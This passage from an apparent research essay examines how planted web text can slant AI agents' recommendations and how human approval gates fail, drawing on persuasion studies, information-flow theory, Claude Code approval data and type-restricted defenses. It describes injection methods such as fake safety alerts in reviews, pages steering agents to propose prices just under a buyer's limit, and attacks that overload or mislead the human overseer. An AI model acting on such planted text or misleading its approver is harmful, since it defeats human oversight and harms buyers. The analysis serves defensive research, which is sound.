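An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), suggests that AI summaries don't generally make reviews more positive. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 7.9% of summaries of Amazon reviews were more positive than the review and 8.1% were less positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral. The models were small or old, and current ones may well summarise more faithfully. So the buying experiment is best read as measuring what happens when a summary does turn a bad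 review into a good one, which is the change an attacker would try to cause.

### Beliefs changed by argument

Most research on AI persuasion concerns political opinions. In the largest set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers told the model which side to argue for, and compared participants' ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

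Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on average, while those told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point, so an attacker would lose little by knowing nothing about the reader. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

These figures come from conversations that lasted nine minutes on average, whereas an agent's report is often a single message. Hackenburg and colleagues also gave some people a 200-word message from the model instead of a conversation. The conversation was 41% more persuasive with one model and 52% more with another, so the effect of the message alone was about seven points. That may be a better estimate of how much a slanted summary can persuade people.

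A follow-up project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments, whether debaters or members of the public, was reliably more persuasive than the AI.

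The explanation seems to be the number of claims the models made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. Across the experiment's conditions, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People said they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. So if a false statement from a web page gets into an agent's answer, the reader is unlikely to catch it just by reading carefully.

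A change of opinion doesn't always lead to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the researchers found no significant correlation between how much a version of the AI changed opinions and how much it raised signing. Supplying facts about the issue was the best strategy for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

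The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who disagreed, but got signatures mainly from people who already agreed, so it is risky to predict purchases from opinion studies. The purchasing manager resembles the people who already agreed in one respect. The manager has already decided to buy a pump, so an assistant only has to affect which seller's pump the manager chooses.

An AI can also persuade people when nobody has asked it for an argument. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Its suggestions affected both the opinions in the posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the writers' answers to a survey afterwards. An agent that drafts a manager's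 report on suppliers could similarly lead the manager to adopt the views in the draft.

### A claim without its author

When an assistant restates a supplier's page without naming the supplier, a boast can sound the same as a laboratory measurement. A manager reading the answer then has to judge the claim by the assistant's reputation. If the assistant was right about the last fifty questions, the supplier benefits from trust it did nothing to earn.

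Combining several sources removes further clues. Someone who reads forty customer reviews may notice that six of them use the same odd phrase and suspect that one person wrote them all. A summary may instead report the phrase as a common opinion. Zhai and Ching (2026) similarly argue that Amazon's AI summaries give fake reviews too much weight because the summaries pick out recurring themes, and fake reviews resemble one another more than genuine ones do. To test this, they compared products that seemed less likely to have fake reviews, such as those sold by Amazon itself, with other products.

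This is evidence about real attackers, since people post fake reviews to mislead buyers. However, Zhai and Ching studied only the summaries, not what shoppers did after reading them.

Readers do pay attention to authorship when they know about it. Knight, Bart and Yang (2025) analysed Yelp restaurant reviews and Amazon product reviews, and found that readers thought less of those that appeared to be AI-written. The effect came from reviews by people without an expert badge. In experiments, telling readers that AI had written a review lowered their opinion of it, whether or not this was true.

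Attributing a text to an AI therefore doesn't always make it more credible. But people expect a restaurant reviewer to have eaten there, which an AI can't have done. If they ask an AI to compare pumps, its authorship may not make the comparison less credible to them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling political messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

An experimenter could measure the effect of losing the source by showing everyone the same claim in the same words, and telling half of them that it came from the seller and half that it came from an assistant. The San Diego experiment leaves the size of this effect uncertain, because its summaries differed from the reviews in content and tone as well as authorship. The reviews also came from customers, whom a buyer has less reason to distrust than a seller.

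### Ignored advice, expertise and fading effects

People also ignore good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors diagnosed cases using either their usual reference sources or those sources plus a language model. Access to the model did not significantly improve their reasoning. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who had only the usual sources, so the doctors who could use it evidently missed much of the help it could have given them.

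The trade magazine Medical Economics calls this reluctance algorithm aversion. It says roughly 75% of studies on the subject found that people override algorithmic advice, even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate than they are. The tendency is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors.

This is compatible with the trial in Pakistan, where doctors followed a model's wrong advice, because doctors can take too little good advice and too much bad advice at the same time. If doctors ignore a third of an assistant's suggestions regardless of quality, they still follow two-thirds of the bad ones. To be safe, they have to reject wrong suggestions more often than right ones, and general distrust of AI doesn't help them tell which are wrong.

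The evidence that expertise helps people resist an AI's influence is mixed. In the résumé experiment, hiring experience made no detectable difference. In the comparison with human persuaders, the AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025) reports that people who knew more about AI were less affected by a biased model, but the correlation was weak.

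Professionals working at their own pace may do better than these experiments suggest. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) compared lists of candidates produced by recruiters, an AI and the two combined on a real recruitment platform. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more human deliberation was associated with fairer results. But the AI had an ordinary bias, and recruiters may already know to look out for unfairness towards women. They would have less reason to look for a preference created by one applicant's hidden text.

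Effects on opinion also fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the change from a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the comparison with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect.

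They found the same with charitable giving. The AI had persuaded people to give Save the Children 14.7 percentage points more of a £1 bonus than professional fundraisers had. When participants got another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect.

Because the influence fades, there is much less reason to fear that chatbots will permanently change public opinion. Fading does less to protect the purchasing manager, who may sign a contract an hour after reading the recommendation. The attacker doesn't need the manager to keep believing in the pump after that. A user who asks the same assistant for advice every day may also be influenced again before the earlier effect has faded, particularly if the assistant has saved a planted note.

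### Warnings, explanations and slower answers

The book experiment tested whether a warning helps people discount a slanted answer. Participants in one group learned at the start that the assistant would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label throughout. As the table shows, the detection score roughly doubled, but 55.5% of participants still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without the warning.

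That difference was not statistically significant, but the groups were too small to rule out a real reduction of around ten points, so the result doesn't show that labels are useless. Even a ten-point reduction would have left sponsored books far more popular than on the search page. The researchers also knew exactly which products the assistant was promoting, whereas a defender against hidden attacks wouldn't know what to label. If an assistant's developers knew which sentences an attacker had influenced, they could simply delete them.

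Explanations have not helped much either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI. When the AI also explained its predictions, their accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a significant improvement. The researchers warned that clinicians might not be able to act as a failsafe against a flawed AI.

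Wilson and colleagues had some participants take a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before choosing candidates. These participants chose candidates who went against racial stereotypes about 13% more often, but none of the comparisons between individual conditions was significant. The test was also specific to racial bias, and it would be hard to design a similar exercise for bias towards a particular pump manufacturer.

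The AI's replies were less persuasive when Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to roughly the length and speed of a debater's, about 55 words after a delay of a minute and a half. Normally the models wrote 294 words in under a second. The limits cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12 and made the AI 4.2 points less persuasive. The AI then did no better than debaters whom the researchers had coached using the AI's own replies.

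The researchers designed these limits to find out why AI is persuasive, not to protect anyone, and they imposed both at once. The delay may have given people time to think of objections, or it may have had no effect. The word limit seems more likely to have mattered, because persuasion closely followed the number of claims. But a word limit would be an awkward safeguard for an agent, because a 55-word comparison of ten suppliers would have to leave out most of what the manager wanted to know.

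### From faulty models to deliberate attackers

None of these experiments on readers involved a stranger altering an AI's answer by planting text in something the AI read. The researchers supplied the wrong diagnoses and the biased hiring recommendations. In the studies of political persuasion, book buying and writing, the researchers told the model what to promote, as a company running its own assistant could. Nobody intended the errors in the San Diego review summaries.

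The results are still relevant because a reader sees the answer but not what caused it. If an attacker's page leads an assistant to give a wrong diagnosis, a doctor has no more reason to doubt it than if researchers had inserted the same diagnosis. The experiments show how people respond to a changed answer, but not how often an attacker could produce one, which depends on the model and on what else it reads.

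Both stages have to work for an attack to affect a purchase. Suppose a planted page increases the chance that an assistant recommends a certain pump by *r*, and a recommendation increases the chance that a buyer chooses that pump by *c*. If buyers respond to altered recommendations as they do to ordinary ones, the page increases the chance of a sale by

*r* × *c*.

For example, if *r* is 50 percentage points and *c* is 40, the chance of a sale rises by 20 points. Halving either figure halves that increase, so a more resistant model protects buyers even if they trust it as much as before.

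An attacker's effect could be smaller than the effect in the experiments, because someone who controls one page in ten can't hold a nine-minute conversation with the reader and has much less control over the wording than a researcher who writes the model's instructions. It could also be larger, because an attacker, unlike a faulty model, can choose a claim that is hard to check and aim it at a close decision.

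People who keep catching a faulty model in mistakes may start to check its answers. But an attack may change only one answer, and a user who has had good experience with the others has no reason to check that one.

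## When a person's approval passes the influence on

Many action gates send their hardest cases to a person, the approver, who accepts or rejects the agent's request. But the approver also reads AI-written text. If the purchasing assistant asks to order forty pumps from the attacker's firm, the manager judges the request using a recommendation that the attacker's page has already changed.

Approval also changes how the company treats the request. It becomes an authorised order that the accounts department has no reason to question, even though a stranger's page helped to shape it.

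### Approval as endorsement

Security researchers call this change of status endorsement. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) defines it as treating information as more trustworthy than the information that influenced it. In a system with integrity labels, an endorsement replaces the label "untrusted" with "trusted" but doesn't change the value. A forged account number is still forged after someone endorses it, but a payment tool that requires trusted input will now accept it.

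Useful systems need endorsement, because without it an agent could not pay even a legitimate invoice. But each endorsement is an exception to noninterference. In *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, Askarov and Myers (2011) called it a continuing challenge to define what security a system with such exceptions still guarantees.

Part of the answer comes from work on secrets. Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust declassification*, introduced a condition for programs that release some secret information on purpose. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, state it simply: an attacker should control neither what the program releases nor whether it releases anything. They illustrate it with a short program:

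if *x* then *y* := declassify(*z*)

The program copies the secret *z* into the public variable *y* when *x* is true. An attacker who can change *x* controls whether the program releases a secret, and one who can get a different secret copied into *z* controls which secret it releases. If an attacker can do neither, they learn no more by tampering with the program than by watching it, and the designer doesn't have to think through every possible attack.

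When this test is applied to endorsement, the manager's approval fails both halves. The attacker's page affected what the assistant proposed, and the reasons in the request affect whether the manager agrees. Such an approval can still be sound. Myers and colleagues found their condition too strict for many systems, so they relaxed it to let a program explicitly endorse some untrusted data, but someone then has to justify each endorsement.

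Cecchetti and colleagues propose one requirement for endorsement, which they call transparent endorsement. A system should endorse a value only if whoever provided it could have read all the information in it. Their main example is a sealed-bid auction between Alice and Bob. Bob can't read Alice's bid, but a badly designed system lets him submit "Alice's bid plus one" as a formula. When the auctioneer endorses the result, Bob wins with the lowest possible winning bid. In another example, a password checker accepts secret data as a guess, so a faulty program can pass it the stored password and let in someone who doesn't know the password.

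Mauling, a term from cryptography, means changing a value by a formula that uses information one can't see. Agents make this easy because the formula can be written in ordinary English. A pump supplier doesn't know the manager's budget, but its page can suggest that assistants propose a price just under the buyer's limit. The assistant knows the limit and works out the figure, much as the agent in Wang and colleagues' experiment filled in the user's needs.

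Transparent endorsement would rule out approving that price, since the supplier could not have read what went into it. But it would still allow an ordinary lie, because a supplier who invents a test result knows everything the result contains.

Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, explain why conditions like these are worth having. They compare a powerful attacker with a much weaker one. Write ⟦*p* | *A*⟧ for everything that a program *p* outputs, and everything an attacker leaks, when *p* runs alongside the attacker *A*. The requirement is that

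for every real attack *A*ᵣ there is a restricted attack *A*ᵢ such that ⟦*p* | *A*ᵣ⟧ ≈ ⟦*p* | *A*ᵢ⟧.

The restricted attacker can only supply values where the program endorses something and read values where it releases something. Kanniwadi and Myers proved, with a computer checking each step, that programs that follow the rules of their small programming language satisfy this requirement. Anyone reviewing such a program can therefore concentrate on its endorsements and releases.

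The result suggests that an agent's designers should examine what reaches the approval screen, although an agent built around a language model isn't a program in that language. If a person's approval is the only endorsement and everything else works, an attacker can influence trusted actions only through what reaches that screen. The theorem doesn't cover whether the person can recognise a bad request.

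### Endorsements that untrusted text leads to

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, take up endorsement in agents directly. They designed LLMbda, a small language for writing agents, and proved its security properties with the proof checker Lean. Every value in LLMbda has a label, and so does the program's current step. The step's label records what influenced the decision to run it. When a program endorses a value, the integrity label of the result is

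(label of the current step) ⊔ (label requested).

As in FIDES, combining a trusted label with an untrusted one gives an untrusted label. So if the program reaches an endorsement only because of something on a web page, the result stays untrusted despite the endorsement. Even if an attacker persuaded a model to write code full of endorsements, the attacker would gain nothing from them, provided the code still had its untrusted label.

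Chains of endorsements can defeat this rule. If an earlier step endorsed the attacker's text by mistake, code built from that text counts as trusted, and its own endorsements take effect. Garby and colleagues suggest permanently marking every endorsed value and refusing to endorse a marked value again, but they don't yet have a precise account of what this guarantees. Office approvals can form the same kind of chain. A manager might agree to save a new supplier's details, and the following week the payment system treats the saved account number as the company's own data.

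LLMbda has no human approver, so a designer who added one would have to decide how to label the person's approval. Most products in effect label it "trusted" because the click came from the user. The logic of LLMbda's rule suggests labeling it "untrusted" when an untrusted page led to the request and supplied the reasons for agreeing to it. Applied strictly, though, that would make it pointless to ask a person to approve anything an agent proposes after reading such a page. An approval can deserve more trust if the person contributes something that the page did not.

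Garby and colleagues discuss two other grounds for endorsing a value. One is that the value comes from a short fixed list. If the list has *n* possibilities, an attacker can pass at most log₂ *n* bits through one endorsement. For ten pump suppliers this is about 3.3 bits, too little to insert a new account number or a paragraph of instructions. But this attacker only wants to decide who gets the contract, and 3.3 bits is enough for that.

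The other ground for endorsement is delegation. When a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the account number could be anything, so it can't be limited to a short list of values. In their view, the user's request justifies trusting the number, because the user decided to rely on the file before the agent read it. The endorsement only "records that delegated trust."

Their test agent, RANDORI, follows this idea. It rehearses a task on invented data, then writes its final plan, including any endorsements, before it reads the real files. On AgentDojo's banking tasks with the model Qwen3.7-plus, it completed 75% of tasks when it could endorse values and 62.5% when it could not, although the margins of error are wide. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs across three models. So a gate on actions can still work when the agent can endorse values. But if the bill in the file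 is forged, the delegation covers it too.

### What an approver can know

People often blame bad approvals on inattention. Information theory gives a separate reason for them, which would apply even to an approver who read every word.

Let *X* be the fact the approver needs to know, namely whether a request is sound or an attacker has corrupted it. Let *A* be the agent's account of the request and *D* the approver's decision. If the approver has only the account to go on, *X* can affect *D* only through *A*. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, then gives

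*I*(*X*; *D*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *A*).

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The decision can't contain more information about the facts than the account does. If accounts of corrupted and sound requests are indistinguishable, the right-hand side is zero, and the approver is as likely to accept a corrupted request as a sound one.

Suppose the purchasing assistant makes 1,000 requests in a year and attackers have corrupted 20 of them. Each request comes with a tidy paragraph about price, delivery and reliability, and nothing in the paragraphs distinguishes the 20 from the rest. A manager who approves whatever reads well will approve all 20. Rejecting more requests on instinct wouldn't help, because turning down 5% of them would stop, on average, one corrupted request and 49 good ones.

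Now suppose the manager checks a random quarter of the requests independently, for instance by phoning the supplier's existing customers, and these checks catch 90% of the corrupted requests among them. The expected number stopped is

20 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 4.5.

On average 15.5 still get through. Checking every request would stop 18, at four times the cost.

The manager can stop more corrupted requests by choosing the right ones to check than by working harder. Suppose 250 of the requests involve new suppliers, and these include 15 of the 20 corrupted ones. Checking those 250 takes the same effort as checking a random quarter, but would stop 13.5 corrupted requests on average. The manager has to use the company's own records to select them, because if the assistant's account determines which requests look unusual enough to check, the attacker can influence the selection too.

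The zero in this example depends on two assumptions that often fail. Managers usually know something that isn't in the account, such as what a pump normally costs or which firm delivered late last year, and this raises the limit. Accounts also don't always read alike. Saxton's agents reported the hidden instructions they found, which would make any approver suspicious. The inequality matters most when the agent failed to notice the attack and the manager has no relevant experience.

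### How approvers behave

The best recent figures on how often people approve an agent's requests come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

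Careful people can still have a high approval rate. In the purchasing example, 98% of requests are sound, so a perfect approver would accept 98% of them. A better measure of care is how often people refuse bad requests, which Anthropic tested by planting some.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

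The same post compares the testers with auto mode, in which a second AI model, called a classifier, decides whether an action may run. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused six of the commands it allowed. Requiring both approvals would therefore have blocked 943, hardly more than the classifier alone.

The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so people protecting a real project may do better. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agent can work without interruption. Neither point easily explains a refusal rate of only 13.6% for commands meant to look dangerous. Unlike the manager in the worked example, the testers could see the command itself. They failed because they did not pay enough attention or did not understand it, so better information would not necessarily have helped.

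Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

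Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that, in an earlier Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

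They may still have been supervising. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports from the same study that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, particularly when something seemed unusual. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. This may work well when a programmer's agent starts deleting the wrong files, but it is less useful against a slanted recommendation, which is designed to look normal.

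Older research on computer warnings found a similar decline in attention. In a 2015 brain-imaging study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues found that visual processing of a warning dropped sharply the second time people saw it. Warnings that kept changing their appearance held attention better. But people do heed some warnings. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings and found that users continued past only about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, compared with 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections.

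People seem to think more about plans than about single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, a 2025 experiment by Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju, 248 people supervised agents on everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. Their involvement could improve the results, but they also trusted plausible plans that were wrong.

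### Attacks aimed at the approver

None of these studies involved an attacker trying to get a request approved. Franklin and colleagues put such attacks in a separate category, human-in-the-loop traps, in which the attacker uses the agent to reach the person who supervises it.

They describe two ways this might happen. An agent under an attacker's influence could produce so much to review that the approver stops reading carefully. Or it could present a harmless-looking technical summary that a non-expert would probably authorise. Automation bias would help the attacker in both cases. More generally, a deceptive request describes a consequential step as routine, or leaves out the detail that would make the approver hesitate.

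There is little evidence so far. Franklin and colleagues cite an incident report in which hidden text led AI summarising tools to repeat commands for installing ransomware as instructions for fixing a problem. They also cite an argument that injections could place phishing links in an agent's answers. Both concern people who follow an agent's advice, and neither measures how often an approver accepts a corrupted request. Franklin and colleagues call deliberate attacks on the overseer "a largely unexplored attack surface" and treat this category as more theoretical than most of the others they describe.

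For a direct test, researchers could give approvers a mix of sound and corrupted purchasing requests, vary how much evidence each request includes, and count how many of each kind they accept. The planted-command study was similar, but its commands were openly dangerous. People missed 86% of those, so there is little reason to expect them to do better with requests deliberately made to look ordinary.

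### Better approval requests

Human approvers can learn from what Anthropic chose to show its automatic approver, a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's exact tool calls. Anthropic's software removes the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the web pages and files the agent has read, because hostile text enters through them. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier judges what the script does. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and tool results, the classifier did worse on a test set of actions that had gone beyond what users wanted.

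A payment screen can apply the same principle by having ordinary code copy the amount, recipient and account number straight from the tool call. The agent's description should appear elsewhere or not at all. An approver would then at least know what they are authorising, and an agent couldn't pass off a new account number as a minor correction.

Seeing the exact operation doesn't tell a person whether it is a good idea. "Order 40 pumps from this firm at £700 each" would accurately describe the attacker's sale. Anthropic's classifier has a related weakness. In its first published results, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as authorising the action. Without the files and web pages, it also can't distinguish a job number the agent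 found in a search result from one the agent made up.

Anthropic has since improved the classifier and reports an outside evaluation in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its models running in auto mode. Like the Gray Swan tests, this evaluation counted only irreversible harmful actions, so it doesn't show whether the agent's reports to its user were accurate.

Independent evidence would help the purchasing manager more. Software could show the supplier's bank details from the company's own records beside those in the request, or a laboratory's test results beside the supplier's figures. In the inequality, adding this evidence, *E*, raises the limit on what a decision can reflect from *I*(*X*; *A*) to *I*(*X*; *A*, *E*).

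That only works if the evidence arrives by a path the attacker doesn't control. A link in the assistant's answer is a poor choice, because the assistant selected it after reading the attacker's page, and a website can show people and agents different versions. The person who designs the approval screen should decide in advance where the evidence comes from. Even then, the evidence covers only the facts that somebody thought to look up, so an approver could confirm that the bank details match without learning whether the pump's seals fail in hot water.

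Reducing the number of prompts also seems sensible, because the testers refused dangerous commands less often as a session went on. If managers caught corrupted purchases at the same rates, they would stop 3.4 of the 20 at the early rate and one at the late rate. The early rate is better, but nearly 17 would still pass. Fewer prompts therefore help mainly when each one comes with better evidence and enough time to use it.

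Combining prompts can also make each approval riskier. When PRUDENTIA prompts the user to vouch for a piece of untrusted text, a user who approves it by mistake endorses everything that follows from that text. A safer design would limit each approval to a single use. For example, the manager might approve an account number for one invoice only, so the next payment to that account would have to go through the gate again.

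Following the idea behind RANDORI, the manager could also give some approvals before the assistant reads anything. For example, the manager could allow it to order from the cheapest supplier that meets five stated requirements, up to £30,000. No supplier's page could then influence that decision or add a sixth requirement, such as a certificate that only one firm holds. A supplier can still lie about meeting the five requirements.

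### Responsibility for the decision

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. Tools that screen job applicants count as high-risk, but an assistant that compares pumps generally would not.

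The Act's original text applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The postponement the European Commission proposed in November 2025 moves the date to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 requires more than an approval button, but making overseers aware of automation bias won't give them information that the screen leaves out. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The second check is useful if both people can compare the images themselves. If two managers read the same slanted account of a supplier, the second might notice something odd that the first missed, but has no new evidence to check it against.

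The legal scholar Ben Green is sceptical of such rules in general. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect. The rules can then do harm by making faulty systems look acceptable and by shifting blame for failures from those who chose or built the system to its operator. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the decision.

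The planted-command study is the kind of evidence Green has in mind. A company could test its own purchasing approvals the same way, by inserting a few false requests each month and counting how many its managers stop. If they stopped only one in seven, the company could no longer describe their approval as its main safeguard.

Defenders of approval can reply that it was meant to catch only some errors. A manager would notice a payment of £2,800,000 that should have been £28,000, or an order for a product the company doesn't use, because these errors are visible in the operation itself and contradict what the manager already knows. People do stop some of them in practice. Anthropic built its test set of 52 actions partly from cases in which its own employees had refused permission. An approval also leaves a record and gives someone a chance to change their mind before the money is sent. Anthropic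 advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to working systems, even with auto mode on.

A person's approval can catch crude errors, which is a good reason to require it for large or irreversible actions. But it isn't proof that the agent's recommendation was sound, because a competent attacker will avoid crude errors.

Legal liability is also unsettled. Franklin and colleagues point out that if an agent under an attacker's influence commits a financial crime, nobody yet knows how liability would be divided among the company operating the agent, the model's developer and the website's owner. They don't mention the employee who approved the transaction, although that employee's name will be in the records. It would be fair to hold the purchasing manager responsible for what the screen showed plainly, such as the amount and the recipient. If the manager had no practical way to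 check the supplier's test results, the company that designed the approval process bears more of the responsibility.

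## Ways to limit influence on the answer itself

If the people who approve an agent's requests often miss slanted recommendations, the agent's designers can try to make the recommendations less slanted. Removing all untrusted text from the user's screen, as Girrens and Wang's SPA can do, would leave the purchasing manager with nothing to compare. Other methods allow some influence but restrict the form it can take, make sources compete, trace which text affected the recommendation, or show the user where each claim came from. Developers can also train the model to give manipulative text less weight.

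### Replies that fit on a form

A quarantined model that can reply only "yes" or "no" cannot pass on a paragraph of instructions. Costa and colleagues built this idea into the labels of FIDES. Besides marking a value as trusted or untrusted, a label can record the value's type, and the types have an order according to how much information they can carry:

yes/no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text.

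The planner specifies the output type before the quarantined model reads anything, and the software running that model prevents it from returning any other type. A designer can then let an untrusted yes/no answer affect a payment while blocking untrusted free text, though the answer may still be false.

Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks did not need it. The cost of a similar design is known from Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. Their quarantined model can return numbers, yes/no values and choices from a list that the designer has vetted. They built an ordinary and a protected version of three agents:

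- A shopping agent buys a product that matches a description. The attacker adds a fake safety alert to one customer review, telling the agent to leave the page and buy something else. In the protected version, the quarantined model scores each review from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supports the product and again for relevance. The buying agent sees the median scores and the number of reviews instead of the text.
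- A calendar agent arranges a meeting by email with someone who, in the attack, asks for the user's private calendar entries. In the protected version, the quarantined model reduces the emails to a list of one-hour slots.
- A bug-fixing agent repairs software after reading a bug report, to which the attacker has added an instruction to create an unrelated file. In the protected version, the quarantined model passes on the type of bug and the relevant files and line numbers. A planner that has not seen the report suggests three repairs, and a model that has seen it picks one by number.

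| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary (%) | Tasks completed, protected (%) | Successful attacks, ordinary (%) | Successful attacks, protected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8 | 22.4 | 31.7 | 0.0 |
| Calendar | 90.0 | 91.0 | 63.0 | 0.0 |
| Bug fixing | 68.3 | 45.0 | 98.9 | 0.0 |

The shopping and calendar agents did no worse, because a few numbers held most of what they needed from the reviews and emails. The bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the explanations in real bug reports, which often matter to the repair. Explaining why one pump is better than another also takes sentences, so the purchasing manager would probably have a similar loss.

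The zeros cover only injected commands. Jacob and colleagues do not try to stop false information, and they acknowledge that an attacker could still mislead the quarantined model about what to put on the form. If a competitor falsely writes that a product broke within a week, the model reads that review correctly when it gives a low score. Using the median gives some protection, because changing one of nine reviews can move the median no further than the next-highest or next-lowest score.

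The protected calendar agent also has a weakness that the test did not measure. It copies a free-text description of the meeting from the emails into the user's calendar. The model that chooses the agent's actions never sees this description, but the user does, so an attacker could put a phishing link where the user expects a video call link.

### How much a few bits can decide

As with an endorsement from a fixed list, choosing one supplier out of ten takes only about 3.3 bits but decides the whole purchase. Deciding whether to place a £28,000 order takes one bit, the same as deciding whether a page is in English. The number of bits depends on how many outcomes an attacker can choose between, not on how much harm each outcome would do.

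Small replies also add up. Twenty yes/no answers allow

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

combinations, which is more than the number of six-digit security codes. If a quarantined model has read such a code, and an outsider can see what the agent does after each answer, twenty answers are enough to leak it. A designer should therefore count bits over the whole task, not question by question. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists for a related reason, because a long enough list of numbers can encode text. A single whole number of unlimited size can do the same, so it needs a range too. Their two review scores allow 11 × 11 = 121 combinations, or about 6.9 bits per review.

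Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, offer a more exact way to describe the damage. They separate contamination, which is untrusted information that gets into an output, from suppression, which is correct information that an output has lost. Let *U* be the untrusted input, *T* the trusted input and *O* the output. The average contamination is

*C* = *I*(*U*; *O* | *T*),

which is how much the output reveals about the untrusted input to someone who already knows the trusted input. Suppression instead compares the output with what a correct program would have produced.

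They illustrate the difference with three one-line programs, each of which is supposed to output a trusted value *t* unchanged. The "xor" operation flips the bits of one value wherever the other has a 1.

- *o* := (*t*, *u*) outputs *t* together with the attacker's value *u*. This is contamination without suppression, because *t* is still there in full.
- *o* := *t* xor *n* scrambles *t* with random noise *n*. This is suppression without contamination, because no attacker is involved.
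- *o* := *t* xor *u* scrambles *t* with the attacker's value, which causes both.

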